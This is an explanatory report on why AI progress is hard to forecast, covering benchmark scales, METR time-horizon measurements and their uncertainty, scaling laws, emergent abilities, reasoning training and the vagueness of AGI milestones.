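The models differ by about as much on the new test as on the old one when scores are on the logit scale, but by about a third more when scores are plain percentages. An analyst can choose either scale, and the choice affects whether progress seems to speed up after the switch to the new test.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require such a scale. METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before is open to this objection, because it assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

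Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but equal proportional increases in them are not equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the growth in that period was therefore less impressive than it looked, which makes the growth since then more impressive by comparison.

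### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. The audit covers public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected systems and records 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight system, but only the developer of a closed system has access to its parameters.

| | Closed | Open-weight | All |
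|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

To learn how capability depends on training compute, a forecaster needs systems for which both are known, and there are only seven. They are a poor guide to the newest models, because no closed system from 2026 in the audit has a compute estimate. Whether an estimate exists depends on what companies choose to disclose, so the systems without one may not resemble the others.

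Costa chose the audit's systems for their relevance to the planned forecast or their importance, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The empty cell for open-weight systems partly reflects the decision to use only version 1.1 of METR's measure. METR measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A different selection could have produced more than seven matches, so the number describes Costa's sample rather than everything publicly known. The lack of compute figures for recent closed models is harder to fix by choosing other systems.

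Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events (73%) came from METR. Those 52 appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems, and METR reads both horizons for each system off a single curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45 (58%). That is still more than half, and any flaw in METR's tasks or methods affects all 26. Forecasters have good reason to rely on METR's measure, which the AI Futures Project has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But nobody else has a comparable long-running series to check it against.

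These gaps most weaken forecasts that infer capability from compute and then estimate a date. Forecasts that extrapolate the trend in time horizons by release date don't need compute figures, but they depend heavily on METR's measurements. Costa accepts that such forecasts can be useful.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench. The next model can't raise these scores much, however capable it is. If a forecaster leaves such tests in an average, progress will seem to slow.

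Researchers respond with harder tests. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law. The best model scored 12%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a new test has no past scores from which to estimate a trend.

Contamination also makes scores too high. If a model's training text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can repeat an answer without having the skill. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. Newer models train on more recent text, so they are more likely to have seen an old test, which makes the trend in scores too steep. Testers can keep their questions secret or replace them regularly, but replacing them creates another version that has to be linked to the old one.

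Some benchmarks are also faulty. Epoch AI reviewed eight of them. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to rate the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### METR's 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. METR (2026) noted in March that version 1.1 of its task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left few tasks to show where its limit was. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

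The table's last column shows how much each interval changes a forecast date if the horizon doubles every four months.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Effect on a forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 8 months |
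| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours | 15 months |

Uncertainty about what Opus 4.6 could already do was enough to move a forecast date by more than a year. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, a METR researcher (2026) said they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

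In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Anyone who extended the trend that summer was starting from a point that METR considered unreliable.

The longer tasks that METR introduced in November raised the ceiling of its measurements, but the title of a paper by Kinniment and colleagues still describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is finding out how long the tasks take people, because paying experts for weeks on a single task costs far more than paying them for a day.

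Even well below the ceiling, a horizon depends on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, on the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. The fitted curve still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third. Replacing a few of those tasks could noticeably change its estimated horizon.

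### The growth rate is more reliable than the level

Many of these errors affect old and new models alike, so they shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

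Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't allow for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at 4.3 months each, correcting for this would delay the forecast date by only about 14 months.

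This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time as well as the level. Second, the second reanalysis found that several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, so we can't tell from them whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Titotal and the AI Futures Project disagreed about this, and over several years the answer can matter more than any of the errors above.

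### From tests to work

Testers prefer tasks that a program can check, and developers find reinforcement learning easiest to use on the same kind of task. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the work that models have been best trained to do. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR has also found that models perform substantially worse when graders judge a piece of work as a whole than when a program checks it.

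METR also bases its task lengths on people who know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that person's work.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap using its own work. In October, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article, and graded the results against a checklist for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so their scores don't mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their results if an employee had submitted them.

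In November, the organisation tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and none met its standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company couldn't simply ask them to check their own work.

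GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work and Fable averaged 82%. A forecaster who had only the index would have missed this 17-point difference.

The study covers one small research organisation, whose staff designed the checklist. The absence of any passes is also less informative than it sounds, because Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task before the October report. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task acceptably in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. The average scores are a better guide to progress, if the tasks and grading stay the same.

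Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. At 80% success, METR's trend implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Defenders of the trend reply that performance on messier tasks is rising at a similar rate from a lower base. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though the time horizons differ widely. If real research also improves at this rate, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so AI would reach a given level of real work less than two years after reaching it on METR's tests.

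Naam disputes that the rates are similar, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. But four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate. The horizons in Naam's comparison were also estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly, and many would lie in the range where METR's summer tasks were unreliable. The 33-fold figure is therefore uncertain, but even a gap half that size would delay the forecast by 16 months.

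### Models that outsiders can't test

Most public measurements cover released models, and the results arrive late. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, and it doesn't promise to test every important model. In August 2026 its page still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Outsiders know far less about unreleased models, and companies control much of what they learn. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models, but the company withheld most of the underlying data. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and tried to identify the unnamed models from the dates. The data fitted a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier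 rate, compared with METR's 1.9. Without the withheld data, readers can't tell which interpretation is right.

How much the delay between internal and public models affects a forecast depends on whether that delay is changing. If the best public model is always four months behind the best internal one, public data give the right growth rate, but a forecast of when a capability will exist is four months late.

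Now suppose the delay grows from two months to eight over two years, perhaps because companies spend longer on safety tests or keep their best models for their own research. Over those 24 months, the public sees only 18 months of progress. Forecasters would conclude that AI was improving 25% more slowly than it really was, and a moderate acceleration inside the companies could be invisible from outside. If the companies then released everything at once, the public trend would show a jump that had not happened inside any of them.

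## Why is overall progress easier to predict than particular abilities?

Before training a large language model, developers can estimate quite accurately how well it will predict text, but they are much worse at estimating which tasks it will be able to do. This is a problem for forecasts of general AI, which are about tasks.

### Scaling laws

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error on a token, or loss, is

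loss = −log(probability it gave the correct token).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a 50% chance and 2.30 if it gave it a 10% chance. Developers average the loss over a large body of text left out of the model's training data.

A scaling law is an equation that relates the average loss to the resources that go into training. The simplest version uses only training compute, C:

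L(C) = E + A / C^α.

Researchers estimate the constants E, A and α from small training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because text isn't fully predictable. Nobody can be certain how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. The other term is a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks it by the same proportion. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute shrinks it by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). On a graph with logarithmic axes, this term is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

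Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a fuller version in 2022. It separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

If developers enlarge the model but not its training data, the last term stays the same and limits the improvement, so they have to increase both.

Scaling curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Nobody has a settled theory of why the curves hold, so they could stop holding. But Sarma and colleagues count them among the few inputs to AI forecasts with predictive value. The curves also make large investments less risky, because a company can use them to estimate a model's loss before it pays for the training run.

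### What an average leaves out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of that text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens. If it learned to add perfectly, its loss on them would fall to zero, but its average loss would fall by only 0.000023, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

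In 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic) drew attention to this contrast between smooth averages and erratic abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The paper compares general performance to seasonal averages and particular abilities to daily weather, which varies much more.

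An average score is easier to predict than the individual scores because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 46 tasks and typically misses each by 10 points, and the errors are independent. The forecast for the average score will typically miss by only 10/√46, or about 1.5 points.

Samir Gadre and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance followed a clear trend when they combined results across dozens of tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same set of 46 tasks one at a time and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse or jumped suddenly.

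Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's scores rose and fell with scale while another's followed a clean curve. Both groups had trained their models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as how many answers the models could choose from. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might eventually fix such problems.

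Overall progress is easier to predict than particular abilities, but it still isn't easy, because averaging doesn't help with surprises that affect every task at once. If a financial crisis halted the construction of data centres, forecasts of average performance would go wrong along with forecasts of particular abilities.

A forecaster also has to think of an ability before predicting it. Ganguli and colleagues found that their larger language models worked better as simple recommendation systems, although the models had seen hardly any data meant for that purpose. Nobody could have extrapolated this trend before someone thought to test for the ability.

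### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They list dozens of examples, including arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. In each case, models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If abilities really appear this way, forecasters can't tell from small models when a larger one will acquire them.

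One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a "bidirectional" model of similar size. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

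Experts have made similar mistakes about common sense. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a few months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, according to 80,000 Hours.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness mostly comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that an answer of L tokens counts only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, then

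accuracy ≈ p^L.

Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, its accuracy rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. The chance per token rises by the same amount each time, but accuracy seems to rise suddenly from near zero, much as GPT-3's did on addition.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested on GPT-3's arithmetic whether a sudden jump in ability can come from the way it is measured. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of having to be perfect, the jump became a smooth improvement. When the scoring stayed strict but the test had many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. A shorter test can miss this, because a model with 0.2% accuracy will usually get all of 100 questions wrong.

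BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, supplied many of the claimed examples of emergent abilities. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. By choosing a harsh enough score, researchers could even make image-processing networks appear to acquire abilities suddenly.

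Other researchers think some of the jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models began to improve only after their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, which a harsh scoring rule can't explain. A 2026 review in *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularities but don't eliminate them. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

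Scoring rules probably explain most of the early examples. Forecasters still have a problem, though, because people often care about the strict score. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits right. A smoother measure can give early warning of a coming ability, but only if someone tracks it and knows how it translates into success at the real task.

### How small gains add up over many steps

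If a model completes each step of a long task with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Suppose a company will use AI for a 20-step job only if it completes the whole job at least 80% of the time. A model that is 90% or even 95% reliable per step is useless to the company, but one that is 99% reliable is good enough. To the company, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model has been improving all along.

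The last column shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model handle tasks about ten times as long. If the error rate per step halves every four months, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about as often. Steady progress in reliability could therefore produce the kind of exponential growth that METR has measured in time horizons.

Compounding also magnifies forecasting errors. At 96% reliability per step, a model completes 44% of 20-step tasks, and at 97% it completes 54%. Here, a one-point error in forecasting the reliability of each step leads to a ten-point error in forecasting the completion rate.

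The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be undone, and neither is quite true. A model that notices and corrects half of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 95% instead of 90%, which triples its success rate on 20 steps. Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose a model completely misunderstands one task in ten and does the others perfectly. It gets 90% of all steps right, like the model in the table's first row, but it completes 90% of the tasks instead of 12%. To predict success on long tasks, a forecaster therefore needs to know how mistakes are distributed and how often the model recovers from them, as well as its reliability per step.

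### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have no long chain of steps, but their scores are also surprisingly hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve well-known benchmarks.

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong answers as well as the correct ones. This is because researchers usually count the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose that a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't on the list, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 20% and the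 same wrong answer 25%, so it gets the question wrong, although its probability for the correct answer is ten times higher.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the researchers measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute. For about 90% of the questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed answers, that share fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

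Performance can be hard to predict even when it improves without sudden jumps. The 2023 paper made such jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence in the correct answer. But in the 2024 study, the Brier score did not restore the connection with compute that was lost once scoring took the wrong answers into account.

### How accurate are predictions of test scores?

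Recent studies have had more success. A group at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted test scores directly from compute (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). They found that

−log Q = A / C^α

fitted the results well, where Q is accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula has no irreducible term, because a perfect model could answer every question correctly, whereas even a perfect model can't predict every word.

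Scores on some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or fall, so no simple formula fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens.

Other researchers predict scores on one test from scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. The researchers then hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the collection. Amin (2026) used a simpler method in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*. He fitted a trend between scores on a coding benchmark and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, then used it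 to predict GPQA Diamond scores for companies whose models he had left out of the fit.

| Study | Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute, and results from smaller runs | 2.0 points on average across 12 benchmarks |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The model's earlier scores and losses | 2.0 points on average across 66 tasks |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Half of the model's other scores | 4.6 points (median) |
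| Amin | One coding score | 9.2 points on average |

These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful, but each prediction covers much less than a forecast of general AI would. Krajewski and colleagues predicted results for runs with at most 6.7 times as much compute as those they had used to fit their curves, which is about 16 months of growth if compute increases fourfold each year. Over three to five years, compute would increase by a factor of 64 to 1,024. Some errors were also larger than the average, such as 5.6 points on a set of mathematical word problems.

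They also fitted the formula only to runs that already scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when a new one will appear. Forecasters of general AI most need to know about abilities that today's models lack.

Longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. OpenAI used models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its average performance on a set of programming problems. But Krajewski and colleagues point out that results on individual problems in the set sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved.

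These methods work best when developers train successive models the same way. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss corresponds closely to ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. But companies change their data between generations, and outsiders rarely know how much compute the newest models used. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release dates in place of the missing compute figures, but a release date doesn't show what changed in training.

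Predicting one of a model's scores from its others requires the model to exist already, so this method alone can't predict when models will reach a given score. It also works less well for newer models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only data from before a model's release plus one of the model's own scores, their median error was 9.2 points. With five of its scores, the error was 4.8 points. These figures understate the error on the unknown scores because they count the known ones as perfect predictions.

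The errors in the table also reflect real differences between companies. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models' scores rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their place on the scale implied, and several did worse than expected on a test that involved images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image test. Amin likewise found that Anthropic's models tended to score lower on science than their coding scores suggested. A forecaster could therefore predict the overall trend correctly and still be wrong about which company's model would first do a particular job.

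### How reasoning training changed the direction of progress

All these equations describe what happens when developers scale up the methods they already use. In 2024, OpenAI used a different method to turn GPT-4o into o1, reinforcing correct solutions to checkable problems. Because both models had the same pretraining, an equation that predicts test scores from pretraining loss would have given them the same score and missed o1's new abilities.

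Training models by reinforcing their correct solutions hadn't seemed to work before 2023. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that errors compound over many steps, and developers can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. A model that is 70% reliable per step gets a 20-step solution right about once in 1,250 attempts, which leaves developers almost nothing to reinforce. At 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. Gradual gains from pretraining could therefore have made the method practical within a short time. Reinforcing correct solutions then makes each step more reliable, so the next model can attempt harder problems.

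Developers could also improve results without further training. When OpenAI let o1 think 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. A scaling law for training compute has no term for how long a model thinks before it answers.

People who were watching only pretraining missed how fast the new method was advancing. In December 2024, three months after o1, OpenAI announced that its successor, o3, could solve 25% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. o1 could solve hardly any. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story the same day about OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-5.

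Even someone who understood reasoning training could underestimate it. In early 2025, Todd argued in the 80,000 Hours guide that the method could be taken much further. That August he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

Pretraining on internet text had improved models across many subjects, but the new method worked best where a program could check the answer. Progress therefore came first in mathematics, coding, and science questions with definite answers. A forecaster in 2023 who expected rapid overall progress would have been right, but would have had little reason to expect AI to solve open problems in mathematics before it could write a good short research article.

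The overall trend held up better than any forecast of how companies would sustain it. Growth in pretraining slowed somewhat because companies found better uses for their compute, and reasoning training took over as the driver of progress. 80,000 Hours notes that a new driver has come along every couple of years. That is a reason to extend the overall trend without knowing what will sustain it, though doing so assumes that researchers will keep finding new drivers in time. The overall trend also changed somewhat, since METR's time horizons began to double faster around the time reasoning models arrived.

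### Will work without clear right answers lag behind?

A program can check a proof or test software in seconds, but no program can reliably assess whether a business strategy is wise or an essay is worth reading. If training depends on such automatic checks, AI should improve faster at proofs and software than at strategy and essays. A system would then be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

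Present systems fit this description. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, but a month later the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees and METR's standard for designing evaluations.

These results show that AI is currently worse at work that is hard to check, but not that it is improving more slowly at it. In Epoch AI's October and November tests, the best score by an Anthropic model rose from 65% to 82%, while the best by an OpenAI model stayed at 65%. If the two rounds were comparable, Anthropic was making rapid progress on this work and OpenAI wasn't. However, two rounds a month apart are too few to establish a trend for either company.

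Some evidence suggests that skills learned on checkable problems transfer to other work. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 also improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it specifically for that. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and fixing it are useful in a contract dispute as well as algebra.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar across many benchmarks. When they predicted a model's score on one benchmark, hiding all the others on the same topic made no detectable difference to the error. If abilities in different subjects were largely separate, hiding them should have made the predictions worse. The result suggests that progress in mathematics goes along with progress in coding and science. It is much weaker evidence about management or research judgement, because most public benchmarks use questions with checkable answers,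 which are the easiest to mark.

Developers can also try to train models directly on work that is hard to check. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, so they can have one model grade another's answers and reinforce the ones it prefers. But models preferred their own output in Epoch AI's tests, so training with such a grader could teach the next model to produce more of the same mediocre work, and no failed proof or crashed program would reveal the problem.

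Real results are a more trustworthy grade, but they arrive slowly. A company can run a program thousands of times in an afternoon, but may need a year to learn whether a product launch was a good idea. 80,000 Hours expects training to work in such areas too, but to take more time and compute. How much more will depend partly on whether developers can find early signs of success, such as customers' reactions in the first week, that predict the eventual result.

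The case for a lag is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence doesn't show how long it will last. A constant lag would delay AI that can do most jobs by a fixed period. If hard-to-check work also improves more slowly, the delay will keep growing, and extrapolating from coding and mathematics to such work will become more misleading.

Even a few weak abilities can keep AI from doing a whole job reliably. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and AI does 19 of them with 99.9% reliability each but makes the right decision in the other only half the time. It would complete the project 49% of the time. Making the 19 easy steps perfect would increase that to only 50%, while getting the hard decision right 90% of the time would increase it to 88%. Until AI gets better at that decision, a company would do better to leave it to a person and let AI do the rest, so it would still need someone who knows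 how to do the job.

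## Why are milestones hard to name in advance when capability grows gradually?

Suppose AI already does most of an office job and gets slightly better every month at the parts it does badly. At some point it will do the whole job as well as a person, but no single month will stand out as the one when it became able to. A forecaster who gives a date still has to choose a milestone for it. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can give dates a year or more apart just because they chose different milestones.

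### No marked point on the way

AI improves in many abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, mostly by small amounts. No event marks the start of general AI the way boiling marks a point in the heating of water, so anyone who wants a date has to choose a threshold. People choose different thresholds because they care about different abilities.

Milestones would be hard to name in advance even if capability could be measured on a single scale, just as nobody can name the day on which a growing child becomes tall. A single scale might be close to the truth, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation across benchmarks.

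Remarks by Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, show how much depends on how a milestone is defined. On his podcast, Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", as pontifexaaman recounts in *The Bridge to AGI*. He added almost at once that many people use it for a couple of months and then it "kind of dies away". If the definition had required the company to last, the answer would have been no. Huang said again in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

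Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI's board could declare on its own. In April 2026 the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*. They may have had other commercial reasons, but a fixed date avoids disputes over whether AGI has been achieved.

Two things can be very different even when there is no sharp boundary between them. People mature gradually, but many countries treat them as adults from their 18th birthday, and this threshold works because everyone uses the same one. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, so each forecast of it has to define its own.

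### How a vague target spreads out the dates

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, makes it possible to put a number on the problem. If two forecasters agree that the horizon doubles every d months, but one of them requires a horizon k times as long as the other does, their dates differ by

d × log₂(k).

| How much the required horizons differ | Doublings | Gap at 4 months per doubling | Gap at 7 months per doubling |
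|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

People could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about how long a project an AI must manage alone before it can replace a programmer. One person could argue for a working month and another for a working year, which is 12 times as long. If a forecaster finds every length within a tenfold range equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the possible dates for the milestone spread evenly over 13 months. Better measurements of today's models wouldn't narrow that range, because the forecaster is unsure which project length to require.

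In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder about 18 months earlier. About six of those months came from cutting the time horizon he required from three years to one, not from expecting faster progress.

He hadn't made his milestone easier, though. He still defined an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. He had estimated the time horizon such an AI would have, and he had good reason to lower that estimate after seeing how useful a model with a much shorter horizon already was. But if two people disagree because they define AGI differently, no new model can settle their disagreement.

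The choice of threshold matters less if progress speeds up. If a model has a three-hour horizon that doubles every four months, it reaches a horizon of one working year about 14 months after it reaches one working month. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap shrinks to about seven months. If the horizon instead took two years to double, a tenfold higher requirement would delay the milestone by more than six and a half years. People who expect slow progress therefore need to define milestones more carefully than those who expect very fast progress.

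### Passing the test without the ability

Forecasters often avoid defining general intelligence by choosing a task that seems to require it. A Winograd schema, for example, is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Readers know that "it" means the trophy because they know how objects and containers work. Researchers proposed these sentences as a test of common sense, but by 2019 a language model with extra training for the task got about 90% of them right. The leading general-purpose model that year was GPT-2, which has a time horizon of two seconds, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two seconds.

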